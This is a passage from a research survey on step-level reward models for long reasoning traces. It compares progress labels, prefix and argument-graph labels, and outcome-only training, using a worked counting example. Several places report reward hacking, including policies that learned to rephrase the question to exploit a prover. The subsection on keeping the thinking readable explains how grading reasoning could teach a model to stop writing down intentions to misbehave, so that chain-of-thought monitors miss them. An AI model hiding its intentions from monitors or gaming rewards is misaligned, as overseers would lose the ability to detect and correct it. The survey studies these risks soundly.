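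A very weak prover fails from almost any starting point and a very strong one succeeds from almost any, so in both cases most advantages are close to zero. According to the theoretical analysis in *Rewarding Progress*, the prover's advantages must vary across the steps that the policy writes and must not conflict too much with the policy's own advantages.

A convenient prover is the policy itself with K attempts and a perfect selector, which succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − V)ᴷ. On a hard problem where a mistake lowers V from 0.05 to 0.02, the same mistake lowers the chance of success with four attempts by about 0.11. In the counting example, S2's drop from 0.72 to 0.50 shrinks to about 0.06 with four attempts and practically disappears with 32. The same prover therefore makes the labels separate good steps from bad ones more clearly on hard problems and less clearly on easy ones.

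The experiments used Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, fine-tuned on competition mathematics. Step-by-step search using a combination of value and prover advantage was over 8% more accurate than choosing among complete answers with an outcome reward model, and 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient. A prover given four attempts worked better than one given two or 32.

In reinforcement learning, the two smaller models ended more than 7% ahead of versions trained only on outcomes, and matched those versions with about a sixth of the training. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best even for the 9-billion-parameter policy. When the team instead rewarded each step by a strong prover's chance of success after it, the policies learned to rephrase the question without solving it, because a strong prover can succeed from a restatement.

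These results support using progress as a training signal, but not as potential-based shaping. The update gives each step its own prover advantage and ignores the advantages of later steps. If it included them, the bonus would reduce to the outcome reward and the choice of prover would hardly matter. The method's benefit therefore depends on giving up the guarantee that comes with potential-based shaping. The results are also weak evidence about self-correction, because the models were not trained to reason at length and the reinforcement learning runs capped answers at 512 tokens.

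### Progress over the episodes of a long trace

Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), including two of the same researchers, applied the idea to long traces in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*. They divided each trace into episodes at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", and measured progress from one episode to the next. Their method explicitly allows for an episode to be wrong and still help a later one.

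To measure progress, Qu and colleagues cut the trace after an episode, told the model that its time was up and had it answer immediately. The value used so far instead lets the model continue reasoning. The counting example has two episodes, S1 to S3 and S4 to S6. A model stopped after the first would probably answer 17, so its measured chance of success would be near zero, even if it would have caught the mistake in the next sentence. An uncorrected mistake therefore lowers the measured chance more, and correcting it raises the chance more. Forced answers can also miss useful exploration, because ruling out an approach may improve the model's later chances without improving its immediate guess. Qu and colleagues leave open whether forced answers are the best measure.

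They first applied the measure to a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In traces with six to ten episodes, accuracy rose with each episode. In traces with 41 to 45, further episodes did not steadily improve accuracy and sometimes made the forced answers worse. Stopping earlier and taking a majority vote over several quick answers often did better than letting the model continue.

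Meta reinforcement fine-tuning adds a reward for progress to the outcome reward. The reinforcement learning version cuts a trace after a random number of episodes, then samples some continuations that keep reasoning and some that answer immediately. It calculates the progress bonus by comparing their rewards, so it doesn't need a separate process reward model. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, with 20 samples per problem.

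| Training | DeepScaleR-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 54.5% | 44.9% |
| Outcome reward (GRPO) | 55.0% | 46.0% |
| Outcome reward with a length penalty | 50.8% | not reported |
| Outcome and progress rewards | 55.9% | 47.1% |

Qu and colleagues describe the gain over the starting model, correctly, as two to three times that of outcome rewards, but the lead over GRPO is only about one percentage point. The token savings are more impressive. The trained R1-Distill model matched its starting accuracy on AIME 2024 with a fifth of the tokens, and GRPO used 1.2 to 1.6 times as many tokens as the trained model for equal accuracy. A length penalty also saves tokens, but it lowered DeepScaleR's accuracy by almost four points.

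A second experiment trained Llama models to write a solution, identify an error, go back and revise. Progress rewards cut the tokens needed by a factor of about 1.6 compared with GRPO. Of these studies, this experiment comes closest to testing progress on repairs, but it measured only final answers and efficiency, so it doesn't show whether the model received sensible credit for each mistake and correction. Progress rewards also used more computation in training, and the team did not compare methods at equal total computation.

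### Turning progress back into right and wrong

*GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also uses progress as an easy way to find incorrect steps. Its relative progress estimate divides the success rate after a step by the rate before it. A step counts as good if the ratio is at least 0.8. Requiring a ratio above 1 worked less well.

In the counting example, S2 has a ratio of 0.69 and fails. S3 has a ratio of 0.90 and passes, although the statement is false, and the remaining steps pass easily. The repair still gets credit, but the thresholds discard the sizes of the changes, so its gain no longer cancels the error's loss. If no sampled completion succeeds after some step, the method sets the scores of all later steps to zero. A repair after that point gets no credit, as under the first-error convention.

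Zhao and colleagues then had a language model judge the same steps and discarded every solution in which any label differed, about 51% of the total. They would have discarded the counting example if the model had marked S3 false. In the remaining 23,000 training examples, the labels for progress and correctness agree. The resulting PRM, with 7 billion parameters, outperformed all earlier PRMs below 72 billion on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution. This result supports combining the two kinds of label but is not evidence for replacing correctness with progress.

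### Whose chance of success, and success at what

One objection is that a step has no advantage of its own, because value depends on the policy. S2 might lower the chance of success from 0.99 to 0.98 for a strong model that always tests its method on small cases, but from 0.60 to 0.02 for a weak model that never checks. The same sentence would then have an advantage of −0.01 for one model and −0.58 for the other.

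For training, this dependence is reasonable, because a mistake that a model always catches does it little harm. But the labels go out of date as the model improves. In *Rewarding Progress*, the policies overtook their provers within a few updates, though the fixed verifiers continued to help. The dependence is a more serious problem for a published dataset of step labels, or for a person who wants to know where the reasoning went wrong. As a model gets better at repairing its mistakes, the advantage of a mistaken step approaches zero, and the label no longer marks the step as a mistake.

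The other main objection is that a false step can reach the right answer by luck. In the counting problem, 33 integers are divisible by 3, and 33 is also the answer. Suppose that after S1 the model writes, "33 are divisible by 3, so 33 are divisible by neither," and stops. The conclusion doesn't follow, but the step raises the value from 0.72 to 1.00, an advantage of +0.28. A correct calculation of the overlap would score lower if it left even a small risk of a later mistake.

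If a trace reaches the right answer by chance after a bad step, sampling other completions from that step will expose the problem, because most of them will fail. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, found that training only on solutions with right answers can reinforce the irrelevant or incorrect steps in them. They added comparisons built around the steps from which the model usually failed to recover, which improved results by the same amount as using eight times more synthetic data. Sampling can't expose a false step that reliably leads to the right number, as in the example with 33.

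More samples won't fix that, because the value depends on the final answer, and the final answer is right. Where the reasoning itself has to be sound, an accurate value can still be the wrong label. The problem is clearest in a mathematical proof, which has no final number to compare with an answer key. Someone has to decide what makes the proof correct before a step's value can be defined.

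## The view that correctness belongs to the state of the argument, not to a step

On the third view, a model's trace should be judged the way mathematicians judge a proof, by the lines that remain in it. If a mathematician crosses out a false lemma and proves the result another way, the lemma doesn't make the proof wrong. Similarly, only the set of claims that the model has made and not withdrawn can be correct or incorrect, and a step matters for how it changes that set.

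This view can handle a case that progress labels cannot handle, the lucky step from "33 are divisible by 3" to "33 are divisible by neither". The number in the conclusion is right, but the argument is faulty because the conclusion doesn't follow from the only claim given to support it.

### Labelling everything written so far

Jia and colleagues argue that later steps inherit an earlier error, which makes their individual correctness "ill-defined". They therefore label prefixes. A prefix is the problem plus every step up to some point, and its label y is 1 if it contains a logical error and 0 if it doesn't. Adding text never removes an error from what came before, so the label can rise but not fall:

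y(s₁, …, sₜ₊₁) ≥ y(s₁, …, sₜ)

The label of the whole trace is the highest label of any prefix. Jia and colleagues call this the weakest-link principle, since one bad step makes the whole chain bad. S3 in the counting example then needs no label of its own, because the text up to S3 already contains the error in S2.

They also used the principle to train a PRM without step labels. The PRM estimates an error probability for every prefix, and training compares the correctness of the final answer with an average of these estimates that gives the highest ones the most weight. Using only the highest estimate failed, because the PRM soon gave every prefix except the last an error probability near zero, which made it an outcome reward model. With the weighted average, a 7-billion-parameter PRM scored 40.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 38.1 for the best other method without human step labels. A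 3-billion-parameter version scored 37.6, compared with 30.9.

Prefix labels fail when a model corrects itself. The labels for the counting example are 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, so the complete trace counts as wrong even though the model finds its mistake and reaches the right answer. Training on final answers contradicts these labels, because the right answer gives the whole trace a label of 0, which forces every prefix to 0. This includes the prefix that ends with the false count in S2, so the PRM learns to accept that count.

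Jia and colleagues treat right answers reached through errors as label noise. In a separate experiment, they replaced 20% of the correct traces with flawed ones still labelled correct, and the ProcessBench score fell only from 64.3 to 62.0. But in the hardest ProcessBench problem set, over half of the solutions that reach the right answer contain a wrong step. A model that routinely corrects itself could produce at least that much noise.

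### Removing what the model has retracted

Jia and colleagues limit their main method to reasoning without self-correction, but sketch an extension to cover self-correction in an appendix. They represent the argument as a directed graph without cycles. Each node is a premise, an intermediate conclusion or the final answer, and an arrow runs from one claim to another that the model derives from it. A step can add, change or delete nodes and arrows. The claims left after all deletions form the active derivation, which contains an error if any of its nodes is false or doesn't follow from the nodes that point to it.

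Any graph that contains a faulty graph is also faulty. A model that never backtracks only adds to its graph, so its labels behave like prefix labels. A retraction deletes nodes, so the new graph no longer contains the old one and the label can return to 0.

A PRM would then estimate the graph's error probability after each step. A step that lowers this probability improves the argument, one that raises it introduces or worsens an error, and one that leaves it about the same is neutral. The ideal labels for the counting example are as follows.

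| Step | Change to the claims that stand | State afterwards | Effect of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Adds the counts 50 and 33 | clean | neutral |
| S2 | Adds 83 as the number divisible by 2 or 3 | faulty | harmful |
| S3 | Adds 17, derived from that 83 | faulty | neutral |
| S4 | Removes 83 and 17, adds the double counting | clean | repair |
| S5 | Adds 67, from 50 + 33 − 16 | clean | neutral |
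| S6 | Adds 33 | clean | neutral |

S3 is neutral because it neither causes the fault nor fixes it, so nobody has to decide whether valid arithmetic on a false number is "right". S5 is still ambiguous, but the ambiguity is reduced to where the person drawing the graph puts one arrow. S5 is clean only if they connect its 83 to the sum of the two counts in S1. If they connect it to the count in S2, which S4 removed, S5 has no support and the argument is faulty again.

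Like advantages, these changes add up to the difference between the first and last states, so making a mistake and then repairing it adds nothing to a model's total. Steps in a sensible approach that fails get neutral marks, whereas the rule of error cessation would mark each one right. Unlike a value, the label doesn't depend on which model continues the trace. However, it doesn't measure progress, so S5 and S6 score no higher than a restatement of the question would, even though they solve the problem. The state of the argument is therefore more useful for checking a solution than for choosing which unfinished trace to continue.

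The extension is only conceptual. Jia and colleagues trained their PRM on traces without backtracking and did not test it on traces with backtracking. To apply the extension, someone would have to turn each prefix into a graph and rewrite the surviving claims as an ordinary solution for the PRM to read, and the appendix gives no procedure for either task. The older PRMs that rejected solutions with corrected mistakes would be obvious candidates for testing it.

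### Claims that a model only supposes

Some sentences in a trace make no claim that could be wrong. For example, a proof that √2 is not a fraction can start by supposing that it equals p/q in lowest terms. Then p² = 2q², so p is even. It follows that q is even too, which contradicts the supposition that p/q is in lowest terms. The supposition is false, but the proof is correct, because its writer never claimed that √2 is a fraction, only that supposing so leads to a contradiction. A labeler who asks whether each line is true would mark the supposition wrong and, under the first-error convention, stop there.

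"Suppose x is even" works the same way at the start of a proof by cases, where the author will treat odd x later. "Maybe try induction" is a plan, which may be poor but can't be false.

A graph can keep a supposition separate from the claims the model asserts and record which later claims depend on it. Once the contradiction appears, the supposition and the claims that depend on it are removed, leaving only the conclusion that √2 is not a fraction. Jia and colleagues' definition does not yet allow for this, because it has no node type for suppositions and treats any false node as an error. Read literally, it would make the graph faulty until the proof was complete.

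*ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) divides a trace into pieces of about a sentence, gives each a role, and connects them with 14 kinds of arrow. One role is assumption, a premise that need not be true and that limits the scope of the claims that depend on it. Planning is a separate role. An "attack" arrow connects a statement to a later one that contradicts or corrects it. A proof by contradiction appears in the graph as an attack on an assumption, while an attack on an ordinary claim can mark a correction.

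The team annotated 31 traces by hand and had language models annotate another 1,260, written by three reasoning models and two ordinary ones. Models checked and corrected a recent step about 19 times per trace and checked a final answer about six times. When a model explicitly corrected a statement, the correction was more likely than the original to be valid and to contribute to a correct final answer. Most erroneous steps in the reasoning models' traces contributed nothing to the final answer. If that holds generally, the number of false steps in a trace is a poor guide to the soundness of its final argument. But the finding depends on graphs that two language models drew and on a third model's judgments of validity.

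### Checking each claim against its own premises

Researchers have tested parts of this approach on simpler reasoning. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) had a language model find the premises of each step, the smallest set of earlier steps needed to verify it. The model then checked each step by itself for mathematical errors, and against only its premises for logical errors.

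Their scheme labels S3 an accumulation error, which is a valid step with a faulty premise. A step that makes its own mistake is a native error. This distinction avoids penalizing S3's correct subtraction or approving its false count. The labels also let a user trace the fault from S3 back to S2.

The larger models found around 90% of the premises or more. On competition problems, GPT-4o labelled 76.5% of steps correctly when it saw only the premises and 66.5% when it saw the whole solution so far. Across most models and problem sets, the gain was between 6 and 16 percentage points. The largest improvement was on accumulation errors. In incorrect solutions to grade-school problems, GPT-4o recognised 13% of these errors with the full text and 45% with only the premises. False alarms also increased, and accuracy on correct competition solutions fell from 98.6% to 91.8%.

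All the solutions came from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, and the scheme has no way to record a retraction. To verify the claim in S4 that "this method" counts the multiples of 6 twice, a reader needs S2, where the method appears. The definition therefore makes S2 a premise of S4, and because S2 is wrong, S4 would be labelled an accumulation error even though it is where the model identifies its own mistake. Premise links can handle self-correction only if they distinguish relying on a claim from criticising it, as the attack arrows in *ReasoningFlow* do.

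### Tracking the state without drawing the graph

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* does handle retraction, but without listing any claims. The PRM described there treats the argument after each step as either valid or containing an unresolved error. For every step it estimates a break probability, that the step makes a valid argument invalid, and a repair probability, that the step resolves or replaces an earlier error. The two combine as follows:

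P(valid after) = P(valid before) × (1 − break) + P(invalid before) × repair

Suppose the argument has a 0.10 chance of being valid after S3, and S4 has a break probability of 0.05 and a repair probability of 0.90. The chance that the argument is valid after S4 is then 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.905. If the repair probability were zero, this chance could never rise above 0.10, and the PRM would be back to prefix labels.

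The team trained the PRM on a fifth of PRM800K and a larger set of traces labelled only by outcome. Since the PRM800K annotators stopped at the first mistake, their labels contain almost no information about repairs. The PRM has to learn about repairs mainly from traces that look invalid at some point but still end in the right answer. Such traces imply a repair but don't show where it happened.

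Removing the repair probability lowered accuracy in step-by-step search from 72.2% to 68.9%, and accuracy after reinforcement learning from 65.4% to 63.2%. Accuracy in choosing among finished answers fell by less than a point. These results support letting a state recover, although they don't establish that the PRM detects repairs. In a more direct check, a Qwen model judged the validity of steps in about 10,000 neighbouring pairs. The estimated repair probability was generally higher where Qwen labelled an error as repaired than where it labelled the error as persisting.

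The PRM may not be tracking the state of the argument. Most steps neither break nor repair the argument, so an ideal tracker would carry the previous state forward almost unchanged. In the trained PRM, changing the previous state from certainly invalid to certainly valid raises the next estimate by a median of only 0.09, so it seems to estimate validity afresh from the text at most steps. Some of this weak dependence on the previous state may be harmless, because the repair probability has little effect when the argument is already valid and so gets little training there.

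Another shortcut is to have the model state what it has concluded. Sarwar, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Thoughts for Improved Reasoning and Context Pruning*, split a million mathematical traces at words such as "Wait" and marked each stretch as an attempt. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model then added the outcome of each attempt in one or two sentences, and they fine-tuned smaller models to write in this format. A labeller could judge only the outcomes and ignore the attempts, though the outcomes in this dataset are not labelled right or wrong.

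One model averaged 73.6% accuracy across seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 71.0% after training on the original traces. A second model averaged 68.7%, compared with 63.6%, but about nine-tenths of that gain came from two small competition sets. When the team replaced the text of the outcomes with meaningless filler of the same length, the first model still averaged 72.2%, so the content of the outcomes accounts for only part of the improvement.

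A further test, by Sarwar and colleagues, bears more directly on whether stated outcomes capture the argument. They deleted each attempt from the model's context once its outcome was complete. Average accuracy fell from 73.6% to 67.2%, and accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 63.3% to 46.7%. They attribute the loss partly to badly placed cuts and poor summaries. The format also has no way to retract an earlier outcome, so in the counting example the first outcome, that 17 integers remain, would still stand after the second gave the number as 33.

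### Claims that models drop without saying so

The main objection is that models often abandon a claim without saying so, as in the bypasses that *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* describes, so the labeller has to infer which claims still stand. Keeping every claim until the model explicitly retracts it would mean counting many of these traces as faulty to the end, even if their answers rest on sound reasoning. Deleting a claim whenever a later one conflicts with it is also risky, because models sometimes propose a correction, reject it and return to the original claim.

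People can apparently draw these graphs consistently. In *ReasoningFlow*, two annotators per trace reached an agreement of 0.92 on the arrows, where 1 is perfect, although they were members of the team and worked from the same division into pieces. Language models do worse. The best one had an F1 of 0.646 on the arrows, so it would miss about a third of them if its precision and recall were equal. Missing one retraction can leave every later state with the wrong label, though confusing two similar kinds of arrow may do no harm. The traces are also long, with an average of 456 pieces for one reasoning model on AIME problems.

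For a finished trace, a labeler can avoid much of the guesswork by starting from the final answer and keeping only the claims that support it. A silently abandoned error drops out because nothing in the final argument depends on it. S2 in the counting example also drops out, if the 83 in S5 comes from S1. The labeler still has to find the supporting arrows, and the method can't guide a search because an unfinished trace has no final answer to start from. The method also leaves most of the mistakes in the thinking unlabeled.

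## The view that the steps of the thinking should not be graded

The mistakes in a model's thinking may not need labels. People who hold this view would treat a trace like a mathematician's scratch paper, which nobody marks. They would reward the model when its final answer is right, however it got there, so nobody would have to decide whether S3 in the counting example is valid.

The best-known evidence for this view is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek skipped the usual first stage of training, in which a model imitates worked solutions, because its researchers suspected that "human-defined reasoning patterns may limit model exploration". The model wrote 16 responses to each question, and a program rewarded them only for right answers and correct formatting, regardless of the content of the reasoning.

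During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. The researchers explain these changes by saying that instead of teaching the model how to solve problems, "we simply provide it with the right incentives". The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version published in *Nature*, adds that human solutions often leave out the reflection and checking that a model needs to learn.

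So outcome rewards can be enough for a strong model to get better at correcting itself. But DeepSeek published no matching run with step rewards, so the result doesn't show that step rewards would have done worse. The starting model also mattered. It had probably seen many reasoning traces in its pretraining data, and two smaller models, with 7 and 16 billion parameters, made no meaningful progress on AIME under the same approach. If every attempt at a problem fails, every attempt gets the same reward and the model has nothing to learn from.

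### Why DeepSeek dropped process reward models

DeepSeek tried PRMs early in the project and gives three reasons for abandoning them. Fine-grained steps are hard to define in general reasoning. It is also hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, because labels from models may not be good enough and labelling by hand doesn't scale. A learned PRM also "inevitably leads to reward hacking", meaning that the policy learns to score well without reasoning better, and retraining the PRM takes more computing and complicates the process.

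The account fills one paragraph of the *Nature* supplement. It doesn't give the size of the PRM, its training data, its accuracy or an example of the hacking. The researchers judged the benefits too small for the extra computation, but published no figures for either. They acknowledge that PRMs are good at ranking finished answers and can help guide a search. They also caution that their failure doesn't mean PRMs can't produce good reasoning models.

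The difficulty of judging intermediate steps is a stronger argument against labelling steps for correctness than against labelling them for progress, which researchers can estimate from sampled completions. Reward hacking affects any learned reward, whether it scores steps or whole answers, so *DeepSeek-R1* avoids both kinds of learned reward on reasoning tasks. DeepSeek later used a learned reward for general helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer use led to hacking. DeepSeek's third reason, reward hacking, is therefore an argument for rewards that a program can check, and it would not apply to grading steps if a program could check each one.

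### The Kimi k1.5 argument

*Kimi k1.5* (2025), the technical report on another Chinese reasoning model, makes an argument that would apply even if the judge of progress were perfect.

1. A model has written part of a trace and could continue in two ways. One step leads directly to the right answer, and the other contains an error.
2. A perfect value function gives the erroneous step a lower value.
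3. Standard training therefore penalizes the erroneous step.
4. But a model that takes this step and recovers learns from trial and error, provided that the reward depends on the final answer.
5. Training should therefore encourage the model to explore different paths, because the goal is a set of strategies that work on new problems and not just high accuracy on the training problems.

The Kimi team calls this a hypothesis and reports no experiment that tests it. Leaving out the value function also made training more efficient, which was reason enough to do so.

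The counting example reveals a gap in the fourth step. With the invented values used earlier, S2 lowers the chance of success from 0.72 to 0.50, an advantage of −0.22. Now suppose that training uses only the final result and compares it with the 0.72 expected before S2. Half the traces containing S2 recover and earn +0.28. The other half fail and earn −0.72. The average credit for S2 is:

0.5 × 0.28 + 0.5 × (−0.72) = −0.22

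On average, the outcome reward penalizes S2 exactly as much as the perfect value function does, but with more noise. The Kimi argument covers only the traces that recover. An accurate value function also rewards the recovery, since S4 has an advantage of +0.45, and this makes the model more likely to check its work after such a mistake.

The argument is much stronger against penalties that remain after the model corrects its mistake. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, and a PRM subtracts 0.5 for every false step and adds nothing for a repair. On a hard problem, a model that keeps trying ideas might write three false steps and succeed 60% of the time, for an average reward of 0.6 − 1.5 = −0.9. A model that guesses immediately might write one false step and succeed 5% of the time, for an average of 0.05 − 0.5 = −0.45, so training would favour guessing. Progress rewards avoid this if the gain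 from a repair cancels the loss from the mistake over the whole trace.

The part of the argument that still stands concerns practice at repairing mistakes. Noisy outcome rewards may take longer to eliminate mistakes such as S2, so the model has more chances to learn repairs such as S4. A model that quickly learns to avoid mistakes on its training problems might be worse at repairing them on harder ones. The closest evidence suggests otherwise. Kazemnejad and colleagues, who estimated each step's advantage from sampled completions, report higher test accuracy for any given training accuracy, so more precise credit seems to have helped their models generalize. But those models did not write the long, self-correcting traces that the Kimi team had in mind.

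Kimi k1.5 also did not learn self-correction from outcomes alone. Before reinforcement learning, the team fine-tuned it on a small set of traces that demonstrated planning, reflection and exploration. During reinforcement learning, they added a reward for brevity. Before weighting, a correct response earned +0.5 if it was the shortest sampled for the problem and −0.5 if it was the longest. A trace that makes and repairs a mistake will usually be longer than a direct solution, so this reward tends to penalize such traces even when they reach the right answer.

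### Value functions on long traces

DeepSeek had a more practical doubt about value functions, also called critics. The more a model revises its work, the less its early text reveals about the final answer, which makes the critic's task harder. The *Nature* supplement reports that on a set of mathematics problems, PPO, which uses a critic, did considerably worse than GRPO, which doesn't. But PPO was run with one setting, λ, at a common default of 0.95, and it nearly caught up when the researchers raised λ to 1.

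The setting λ controls how much later events in a trace count towards a token's credit. When λ is 1, the final reward counts in full for every token. When it is 0.95, a later event's influence shrinks by 5% for each token of distance, so less than 1% remains after 100 tokens.

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, found two faults in the usual PPO setup. First, the critic often starts as a copy of a reward model trained to score only finished answers. The critic therefore gives unfinished text low scores, which makes early tokens look better than they are, and training then shortens the traces. Second, with λ at 0.95, the final reward barely affects what the critic learns about the early part of a long trace.

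Their method, VC-PPO, trains the critic on complete responses before reinforcement learning begins. It then uses a λ of 1 to train the critic and a separate λ to calculate credit for the policy. The table gives accuracy on AIME for a model with 32 billion parameters and a limit of about 8,000 tokens.

| Method | λ for the policy | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.95 | 5.6% |
| GRPO | no critic | 35.8% |
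| VC-PPO | 0.90 | 34.3% |
| VC-PPO | 0.95 | 41.3% |
| VC-PPO | 0.99 | 41.9% |
| VC-PPO | 1.00 | 29.4% |

With twice the token limit, VC-PPO reached 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%. The two methods were about level on science questions and programming.

The last four rows bear on the Kimi argument. With λ at 1, a mistake in a trace that recovers gets full credit for the final reward, as the Kimi team wanted. With λ at 0.95, a repair 100 tokens later adds almost nothing to the credit for the mistake, so with an accurate critic, the mistake would be penalized even in a trace that succeeds. If such penalties badly damaged long reasoning, 0.95 should have done worse than 1, but it did 12 points better. Yuan and colleagues attribute the improvement to less noisy training. Accuracy on AIME doesn't show whether the critic detected mistakes, and Kazemnejad and colleagues found that ordinary critics often fail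 to identify which steps contribute to success.

*VAPO* (2025), from the same company, ByteDance, builds on this method and moves λ closer to 1 for longer responses. It reached 60.4% on AIME 2024 with a model of the same size, more than 10 points above DAPO, the best earlier method without a critic. VAPO makes other changes, including extra training on correct responses, so the lead doesn't measure the critic's contribution alone.

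These results are good evidence against the claim that value functions are unsuitable for long traces, but they are not evidence for grading the thinking. Yuan and colleagues' reward program scored only the final answer, and the critic learned only to predict that reward. Someone could accept both methods and still object to labelling any step right or wrong.

### Whether final answers carry enough information

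*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that step labels can have a smaller information advantage over a final answer than they seem to have.

They compare data that records a reward for every step with data that records only the total. Their method looks for a function r that assigns rewards to individual steps so that the rewards in each trace add up to its recorded total R. It chooses the function with the smallest squared error:

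minimize Σ (r(s₁) + … + r(s_H) − R)²

The sum runs over all traces, and H is the number of steps in each. The fitted rewards can then replace the missing step rewards.

The obvious danger is that the function overrates one step and underrates another, so that the errors cancel and the total still looks right. The proof relies on different traces passing through the same intermediate state. If traces reach a state by many routes and leave it by many others, the errors before and after it can't cancel in all of them unless both are small. With high probability, the error in estimating how well a policy performs is at most a constant times:

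√(H³ × C × log N / n)

Here n is the number of traces, N is the number of candidate reward functions, and C measures coverage. C is the largest ratio, across all states and actions, of how often the policy takes an action in a state to how often the policy that produced the data did. The formula leaves out a small term for the required confidence.

The proof assumes that a fixed policy produced all the data in advance and that the true reward function is among the candidates. Its claim that outcome supervision is statistically no harder also ignores factors that grow as a power of the number of steps. Under this formula, going from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the number of traces needed by 1,000, although real training may need far fewer.

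Coverage is the main difficulty for language models. A model's state is usually all the text so far, so two traces that differ in one early word never reach the same state again. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie acknowledge that C then essentially compares whole traces, and such a ratio can grow exponentially with length. Learning from step rewards has the same coverage problem, so the theorem still gives it no clear advantage, but the theorem doesn't show that outcomes alone will be enough for long traces. Judging the state of the argument might help in principle, because a method could treat a detour and a direct solution as having reached the same state if both end with the same claims still accepted.

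The theorem also concerns step rewards that add up to the outcome. Truth labels don't add up this way, since the counting example contains two false steps and still gets full credit, so even a perfect solution to the fitting problem may not show which steps are true. Progress labels fit the theory better, because the same paper proves that any policy's advantages can serve as step rewards without changing which policy is best, whereas rewarding the value after each step can lead to a worse policy.

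Jia, Rakhlin and Xie conclude that any gap in practice between grading steps and grading outcomes probably comes from the algorithms, not from a lack of information in the outcomes. Lightman and colleagues found such a gap when they compared the two on identical training sets, even when the same large PRM supplied both kinds of label. But the solutions were mostly straightforward, and the experiment tested how well the trained models chose among finished answers. DeepSeek also considers PRMs effective for that use.

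*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) claims that, for a chain of H steps, learning from outcomes takes roughly H/ln H times as many examples as learning from step labels. For 20 steps this is about 6.7, which is also the ratio measured in its experiment. The claim is compatible with the theorem, which ignores differences of this size. However, the paper recommends step labels only when somebody can verify that the chain contains no redundancy, and traces full of rechecked and abandoned claims are unlikely to meet that condition.

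Outcome training may even teach a model to check steps without step labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a model that writes out its thoughts about a solution before predicting whether the outcome is right. If the model can't guess this from superficial features, and the outcome depends closely on which steps are correct, thoughts that lead to accurate predictions must contain information about the steps.

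The guarantee weakens when the outcome depends less closely on the steps. Self-correction has this effect if the labels mark only false statements or the first error. A false S2 doesn't determine whether the final answer is wrong, because a later step may correct the mistake. The model could predict the outcome well by checking only the last few steps.

### Keeping the thinking readable

Safety is a separate reason to leave the thinking ungraded. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) discusses automated monitors that read a model's thinking and flag signs of harmful behaviour, so that people or other systems can block or review the response. Because training usually doesn't reward or penalize the thinking directly, the thinking may contain things that training discourages in the final output, such as an intention to misbehave. If a grader penalized them in the thinking too, the model might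 learn to stop writing them down without changing its behaviour.

This argument applies most directly to grading the thinking for good conduct. A PRM that checks arithmetic doesn't penalize a model for revealing its intentions, although it could teach the model to leave doubtful claims unwritten. DeepSeek's training of R1, the successor to R1-Zero, looks odd given this argument. DeepSeek didn't grade the mathematics in the thinking, but *DeepSeek-R1* describes a safety reward that covered the whole response, including the reasoning. Another reward encouraged the model to think in a single language, which made traces easier to read but slightly reduced performance.

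The evidence so far is fairly reassuring about ordinary training. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict relevant properties of a model's behaviour. It reports that reinforcement learning at current scales doesn't appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully, and that models which think for longer tend to be easier to monitor. The finding about reinforcement learning doesn't isolate the effect of step rewards.

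During some reinforcement learning for its recent models, OpenAI also accidentally let the language models that helped set the rewards read the chain of thought. OpenAI's analysis found that this hadn't damaged monitorability, and Redwood Research mostly agrees in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. So some exposure to graders doesn't necessarily make the thinking uninformative. A PRM would apply much more pressure, because it would score every step specifically to change how the model thinks.

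### Grading only the written solution

Reasoning models usually write a separate solution after they finish thinking, so a grader can judge that solution without grading the thinking. When DeepSeek trained R1 to be helpful, it similarly had the reward model score only the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning.

A grader that reads the solution could extend training to problems where checking the final answer is not enough. The Kimi team left out proofs, multiple-choice questions and true-or-false questions because a model can get credit for them with faulty reasoning. They also removed problems whose answers a model could guess within eight attempts without writing any reasoning. The grader could accept a proof only if its argument holds and reject a lucky guess.

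For the counting problem, the written solution might state that 50 numbers are divisible by 2, 33 by 3 and 16 by both, so 50 + 33 − 16 = 67 are divisible by at least one of them and 33 by neither. It would leave out the false count in S2 and the subtraction in S3. Step labels are much easier to apply to a finished solution because it seldom retracts anything, so graders don't have to work out which claims still stand. The first-error convention also works again, since a mistake in the solution is one that the model failed to correct.

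The grader is still a learned judge in most cases, so the policy may learn to exploit its errors. The solution need not reflect how the model found the answer. A model could reach 33 by luck and then write a sound argument for it, which is fine for a reader who only wants a valid proof but a problem for a safety monitor that relies on the thinking to explain what the model did. A grade on the finished solution also comes too late to guide a search while the model is still working.

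## Where one step ends and the next begins

Anyone who grades the thinking must first divide it into steps. The difficulty of defining a step was one of DeepSeek's reasons for dropping PRMs. The counting example was already divided into S1 to S6, but other reasonable boundaries give the same text different labels.

### The same text at different sizes

S2 contains a true claim, that 50 + 33 = 83, and a false one, that 83 of the integers are therefore divisible by 2 or 3. A labeller who judges each sentence separately can mark the first claim right and the second wrong, but one who judges S2 as a whole has to mark it wrong.

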